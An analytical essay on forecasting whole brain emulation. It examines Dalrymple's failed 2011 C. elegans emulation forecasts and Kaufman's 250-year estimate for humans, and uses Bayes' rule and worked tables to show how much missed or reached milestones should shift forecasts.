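By Dalrymple's own figures, the chance of missing the 2014 date was 24%, and the chance of missing both the 2014 and 2020 dates was 0.2%. If he missed the first, the chance of missing the second was therefore 0.002 / 0.24, or 0.8%, so he should still have been 99.2% confident of success by 2020. He was treating a miss in 2014 as a short delay and as almost no evidence that he had misjudged the task.

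One reader objected that 0.2% hardly left room for a collapse of civilisation, let alone more ordinary setbacks. Dalrymple answered that 0.04% was for some event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% was for the worm being so hard that it would take eight years. He also accepted that the estimate was an example of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The two figures add up to the full 0.2%, so he allowed no chance that he and everyone else would stop working on the problem, though he left his project the next year.

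Other readers suggested simple corrections. One suggested taking 10 to 15 percentage points off any forecast about technology, which would have lowered Dalrymple's figures to 61–66% and 85–90%. Another correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015, based only on the view that PhD students are usually far too optimistic in their first year or two.

Nobody had agreed on a test for whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional". When the reader who wanted checkable predictions asked how anyone would judge this, Dalrymple replied that writing an objective test usually takes months, and that he would know he had succeeded when the result satisfied him. The reader entered both predictions on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts, where they were later marked wrong.

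### The arithmetic behind 250 years

Kaufman revised his post into *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, which contains his estimate for humans. It amounts to a short formula:

T = D × Y / B

*Y* is the number of years the worm takes. Kaufman counted 15 years of work so far and expected another ten "with the people currently working on this", which makes 25. *D* is how much more discovery and innovation a human emulation needs than a worm emulation, which he put at 100 times. *B* is how much faster the work would go once early successes attracted more people, which he put at ten times. So

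T = 100 × 25 / 10 = 250 years.

In the comments on his first post, he had counted from the 1986 map of the worm's wiring, which made *Y* 35 years and the answer 350. The table shows both versions, then the effect of changing each of the other inputs by a factor of ten, one at a time.

| Years for the worm | Extra difficulty of a human | Speed-up from more people | Years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
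| 25 | 100 | 10 | 250 |
| 35 | 100 | 10 | 350 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

Of the three inputs, only the number of years for the worm is based partly on the historical record, and disagreement about when to start counting changes the answer by 40%. The other two are guesses, and a tenfold error in either would change the answer from 250 years to 25 or 2,500. Kaufman wrote that there were "huge uncertainties" and concluded only that he didn't expect anyone to upload a person this century.

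When a reader said there was no good evidence for a difficulty ratio of 100, Kaufman listed reasons why methods for the worm would not be enough for people. The worm is transparent and thin enough for chemicals to reach all of it at once, and it has few inputs and outputs and doesn't learn much. These are good reasons to think human emulation is much harder, and the later trouble with recording large brains supports the point about transparency. But they don't tell us the ratio, and Kaufman agreed that they were not strong evidence.

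Another reader suggested that the ratio might be small. If the hardest part is understanding what each neuron does, then doing that for the worm is much of the work for larger brains too, and the worm emulation will come only shortly before the others. The worm should be easy, with a long gap afterward, if the hardest part is the complicated wiring. Biologists have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years and still can't emulate the worm, which fits the first explanation better. On that explanation, we should expect the worm emulation to come late even if human emulation is fairly close.

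The formula doesn't account for this. Its estimate for humans is proportional to the time spent on the worm, so each extra year on the worm adds ten years for humans. By Kaufman's count, work on the worm began around 1996, so even if someone finished tomorrow, the formula would give about 300 years for humans.

### The 2021 review and the figure of 58 years

In October 2021, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* revisited both forecasts. It found that neither OpenWorm nor Dalrymple's Nemaload had produced a working simulation, and ended by repeating Kaufman's early remark that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

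The author then added three updates. In the first, based on Kaufman's 2014 post and Dalrymple's remark about needing $1 million, the author concluded that the recording technology was undeveloped and lacked funding. The second was about a 2020 talk. An audience member remembered the speaker, whom the author took to be Dalrymple, saying that people could now build the technology but nobody was interested in it. In the last, the author pointed readers to comments from people in the field, including Dalrymple, and said that things were getting better.

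In a later note, the author admitted missing both the 2014 post and the account of the talk in the original search, and said the post was never meant as a forecasting exercise, though many readers had used it as one. The author also wrote that nobody had recorded Dalrymple's predictions on PredictionBook, but they had been there since 2011.

Kaufman joined the discussion and maintained that a delay in emulating the worm was a bad sign for human emulation. A reader asked whether he would still think human emulation was 58 years away if someone demonstrated convincing emulated worms in 2042. Kaufman answered that he would expect it to be at least that far off. He said the human problem was far larger, and that taking more than 40 years to emulate the worm would push his forecast for human emulation later.

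The 58 years is the time from 2042, a date the reader invented, to 2100, the end of the century in which Kaufman had said nobody would be uploaded. It shouldn't be quoted as his forecast. If the worm took 46 years, from 1996 to 2042, his formula would instead put human emulation 460 years away. By 2021 Kaufman was evidently relying on the direction of his argument rather than its arithmetic.

He had revised his view once before, for a different reason. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* he reported little change in worm simulation since 2011, but thought the prospects for human emulation had worsened substantially because Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was slowing. Computing power now looks like one of the smaller obstacles.

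### The argument that hardly anyone tried

Dalrymple replied to the review with details of his budget. Google co-founder Larry Page had given on the order of $10,000, and the investor Peter Thiel on the order of $100,000. The full project needed about $1 million, and Thiel lost interest before it was finished.

Dalrymple admitted that he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. He thought people did very little work towards uploading a worm from 2014 to 2017. Once or twice a summer undergraduate intern looked into it for a month, which he guessed was 3 to 8% of the world's total effort. If so, the total was roughly one to six person-years over four years. Kaufman's formula counts calendar years, so those four years add 40 years to his estimate for human brain emulation, an estimate that would hardly have changed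 if the formula counted person-years.

Dalrymple also explained why scientists had little reason to take up Nemaload. Academics do best with projects that advance one specialty, but it required advances in at least six, from worm genetics to computer vision. Success would have shown that a worm's nervous system stores what the worm has learned, which most neuroscientists already believe. A half-finished version would have been even less useful, since a recording of half the neurons might reveal that a worm was looking for food, but researchers could learn that by watching it. Funders who want treatments for human diseases also have little interest in the worm, because its nervous system is so different from ours. A good supervisor would therefore have advised an ambitious student against the project.

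Zanichelli and colleagues similarly think that work combining so many kinds of engineering may suit start-ups and focused research organisations (non-profits set up to build one thing) better than university laboratories.

One of the review's readers compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket upright. Airliners first landed automatically in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a booster that had carried a payload until 2015, much later than one might have expected. Another reader added that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed upright in 1993 on a budget of about $60 million. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, it would have been a mistake to conclude that success was centuries away. On this view, progress comes suddenly, with little visible until the parts are ready and someone pays to put them together.

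Kaufman thought the comparison was wrong. He said his use of the worm to estimate the date of human emulation was more like using rocket landings to estimate the date of a self-sustaining colony on Mars. That is fair, but it also weakens his case. If worm emulation is only a small part of what human emulation needs, its date is weaker evidence about the human date, whether the worm emulation comes early or late.

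There is now better evidence on whether anyone had made a serious attempt. In 2025 Boyden and Körding proposed the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at building a whole nervous system from measurements of its parts, so they evidently did not count any earlier project as one.

Lack of money can't be the only reason Dalrymple missed his 2014 deadline, because the tools he needed were not ready in time. A well-funded project's success or failure can also be hard to judge. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project about €1 billion from 2013, and Asterisk calls the project's goals "ambitious yet vague". Many scientists had thought the goals unrealistic from the start, so they had little reason to change their forecasts when the project did not meet them.

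### Weighing a miss

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the two sides differ. Let "near" mean that someone will emulate a human brain by 2075, and "far" mean later or never. When a worm milestone is missed,

odds of near after the miss = odds before × P(miss | near) / P(miss | far).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the miss if human emulation is near with its probability if human emulation is far. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the forecast should move. The numbers below are illustrative.

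Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that human brain emulation is near rather than far, and a team makes a serious effort to emulate the worm by a certain date. If the team has a 0.2 chance of missing the date when human emulation is near and a 0.8 chance when it is far, the likelihood ratio for a miss is 0.25. A miss therefore changes the odds to 1 to 4, which lowers the probability that human emulation is near from 50% to 20%. Kaufman treats the worm in roughly this way.

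Now suppose there was only a 20% chance that anyone would make a serious effort, and that a miss was certain if nobody did. Then

P(miss | near) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84

P(miss | far) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96

The likelihood ratio is now 0.875, so the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. The drop is small because the milestone would usually have been missed anyway.

| Chance of a serious effort | Probability of "near" after a miss |
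|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

With the same numbers, a success would still raise the probability to 80%, however unlikely a serious effort had been, because it could not have happened without one. So for a neglected animal, a forecaster should change the forecast a lot after a success but very little after a miss.

The figures of 0.2 and 0.8 are probably too far apart for the worm, because so much of the difficulty of human emulation lies in recording and mapping a large brain. With 0.5 and 0.7 instead, a miss after a serious effort would lower the probability only to 42%. If there were a 20% chance that a serious effort had been made, a miss would lower the probability only to 49%.

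Even if progress comes in steps, with nothing visible before each one, a forecaster can still learn from how long the wait for a step has been, provided people were working during it. Suppose a team is making a serious effort and has a fixed chance of a breakthrough each year, 10% if human emulation is near and 1% if it is far. The chance of ten years without a breakthrough is then 35% in the first case and 90% in the second. After ten such years, a forecaster who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should lower the probability that human emulation is near from 50% to 28%.

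The lack of effort may itself be evidence. Funders might avoid the worm because they have good reasons to think brain emulation is a long way off. If the chance of a serious effort was 30% in the near case and 10% in the far case, a miss would lower a 50% chance of the near case to 44%, rather than to the 47% above.

Lack of funding is a good reason not to conclude that the worm is extremely hard to emulate. But the date of an emulation also depends on whether people pay for the work, and 15 years in which few did are some evidence that this could continue. Dalrymple's forecast failed partly because funding was scarce. Anyone who cites lack of funding to defend an early date should say what has changed about the funding.

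A forecaster also learns little from a missed milestone unless they expected it to be reached by then. The median neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave 2045 as the date for a worm emulation, so the lack of one in 2020 should hardly have surprised them. Kaufman had expected one around 2021, and so had more reason to reconsider.

### When a 99.8% forecast fails

A failed forecast is also evidence about the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied calculations that put the chance of a disaster at, say, one in a billion. They point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event *X* is

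P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

When the argument implies that *X* is extremely unlikely, the last term of the sum can be far larger than the rest. If *X* then happens, the most likely explanation is that the argument was flawed. Ord and colleagues note that the same applies to extremely high probabilities, such as Dalrymple's.

Let *X* be the failure to simulate the worm by 2020. If Dalrymple's model of the problem was sound, the chance of failure was 0.2%. Suppose an onlooker in 2011 had been 99% sure that the model was sound, and thought failure certain if it was not. The onlooker's chance of failure would have been

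0.002 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.012,

or 1.2%, six times Dalrymple's figure. After the failure, the probability that the model was flawed becomes

0.01 / 0.012 = 0.83.

A 1% doubt about the model has grown to 83%, mostly because the later deadline was missed. When the 2014 date passed, the doubt would have risen only to 4%, because Dalrymple had allowed a 24% chance of missing it. These figures assume that a flawed model guarantees failure, but if such a model led to failure only half the time, the doubt would still have reached 72%.

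A prior doubt of 1% was generous to Dalrymple, because his informal argument about a project he had only just begun was surely more likely to be flawed than a published paper. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they regard retractions as a lower limit on serious errors. Dalrymple allowed a total of 0.2% for failure, which falls within that range.

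We can't tell from the 83% what the flaw is. Dalrymple may have underestimated the biology, the microscopes or how soon people would lose interest, and only some of these mistakes would matter for human emulation. The failure is a good reason to stop relying on his model for any later dates, but it does little to justify a model that puts human emulation centuries away, since that model could be flawed too. Someone who gave human emulation a 0.1% chance this century would need to be very sure of the argument for that estimate.

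### When a model passes a test

Reached milestones need the same treatment. A pass is strong evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed.

The table compares two hypothetical tests, assuming a 50% prior chance that a model correctly reproduces the animal's causal mechanisms. The easier test checks whether a simulated animal moves in a lifelike way. The harder test checks whether the model predicts what happens when experimenters switch on neurons they have never tested.

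| Test | Right model passes | Wrong model passes | Chance model is right after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike movement | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| New perturbations | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

Nearly every wrong model passes the test of lifelike movement, so a pass is very little evidence that a model is correct, and a failure is more informative. Correct models fail the harder test more often, 40% of the time, but passing it is much stronger evidence that a model is correct.

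The effect on a forecast about humans is smaller still. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers already have a correct model of the small animal if human emulation is near, and a 30% chance if it is far. A model that passes the harder test then raises the chance that human emulation is near from 50% to 64%. A model that passes the test of lifelike movement raises it to 50.4%, a change too small to be worth recording.

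Researchers can partly measure how often wrong models pass by testing models they know are wrong. The simulated fly that walked with a worm's connectome is one wrong model that passed. Researchers can make many more to test by scrambling the wiring, as long as they tune each scrambled version as carefully as the real one.

Fixing a model's values in advance also makes it harder for a wrong model to pass. Minnick and colleagues kept the Berkeley model's values for their fly, so they could not adjust them when a pathway failed. The pathways that passed are therefore better evidence than a video in which everything works. Eon Systems itself called its virtual fly "still very much a work-in-progress", and a forecaster can reasonably leave it out of the record of reached milestones.

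Publicity adds another bias, because companies and laboratories announce their successes and often don't report failed attempts. If a team tries 20 versions of a wrong model, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many versions the team tried, or to see the prediction before the experiment.

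### How to record a milestone forecast

Most of the confusion over the 2011 forecasts came from what nobody had written down. Dalrymple gave dates and probabilities but didn't state a test or a funding assumption. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) raises the possibility of a working copy of some small animal's brain within several years. As a forecast, this is even harder to check because it doesn't specify an animal, a final date or a probability.

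A useful record needs four entries. The example on the right of the table is invented.

| Entry | Dalrymple, 2011 | A fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "complete functional simulation", judged by his own satisfaction | predicts, before the experiment, how each recorded neuron in new worms responds when one is stimulated, and clearly beats scrambled wiring tuned with equal care |
| Date and probability | 76% by June 2014, 99.8% by January 2020 | 40% by the end of 2033, given the funding |
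| Assumed funding | none stated | one team spends at least $50 million by the end of 2030; otherwise the forecast is void |
| Planned update | none stated | chance of human emulation by 2075 goes from 50% to 62% on a pass and to 42% on a miss |

The Metaculus question about a model from Kording's proposed worm project already covers most of this. It applies only if the project received funding by 2025, so if the money never came, the lack of a model in 2031 shouldn't count as a failed attempt. But forecasters don't have to say how the answer would change their view of human emulation.

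The planned update has to be consistent with the other entries. Before the result is known, the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must equal the present forecast. In the example,

0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 42% = 50%.

A forecaster who planned to raise a forecast from 50% to 62% if a milestone was reached, but leave it at 50% if the milestone was missed, would be mistaken, because the forecast could then only rise. Reaching a milestone should raise the forecast only if missing it would lower it.

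The size of the planned update also helps in choosing which milestones to follow. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to do this for forecasts of the risk of human extinction from AI. They asked experts to name events with at least a 10% chance that would greatly change the experts' views. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their forecasts if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each was expected to change a forecast, so an event that would greatly change a forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

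Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were only eight forecasters, but popular questions may well be poor indicators, since people choose them for reasons other than how informative they are.

A simple way to rank milestones is by how much each would change the forecast on average. In the earlier worm example, if a serious effort is certain, the forecast will move by 30 percentage points whether the team succeeds or fails. If there is only a 20% chance of a serious effort, the average change is 6 points, because there is a 10% chance of a success that moves the forecast by 30 points and a 90% chance of a miss that moves it by about 3. Paying for a serious effort on the worm would therefore make the milestone five times as informative,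 even if the effort failed.

Forecasters should also write down several dates for the same test, as Dalrymple did, and work out what they imply together. Someone who noticed in 2011 that missing the first deadline would leave them 99.2% sure of meeting the next might have lowered both probabilities before the work began.
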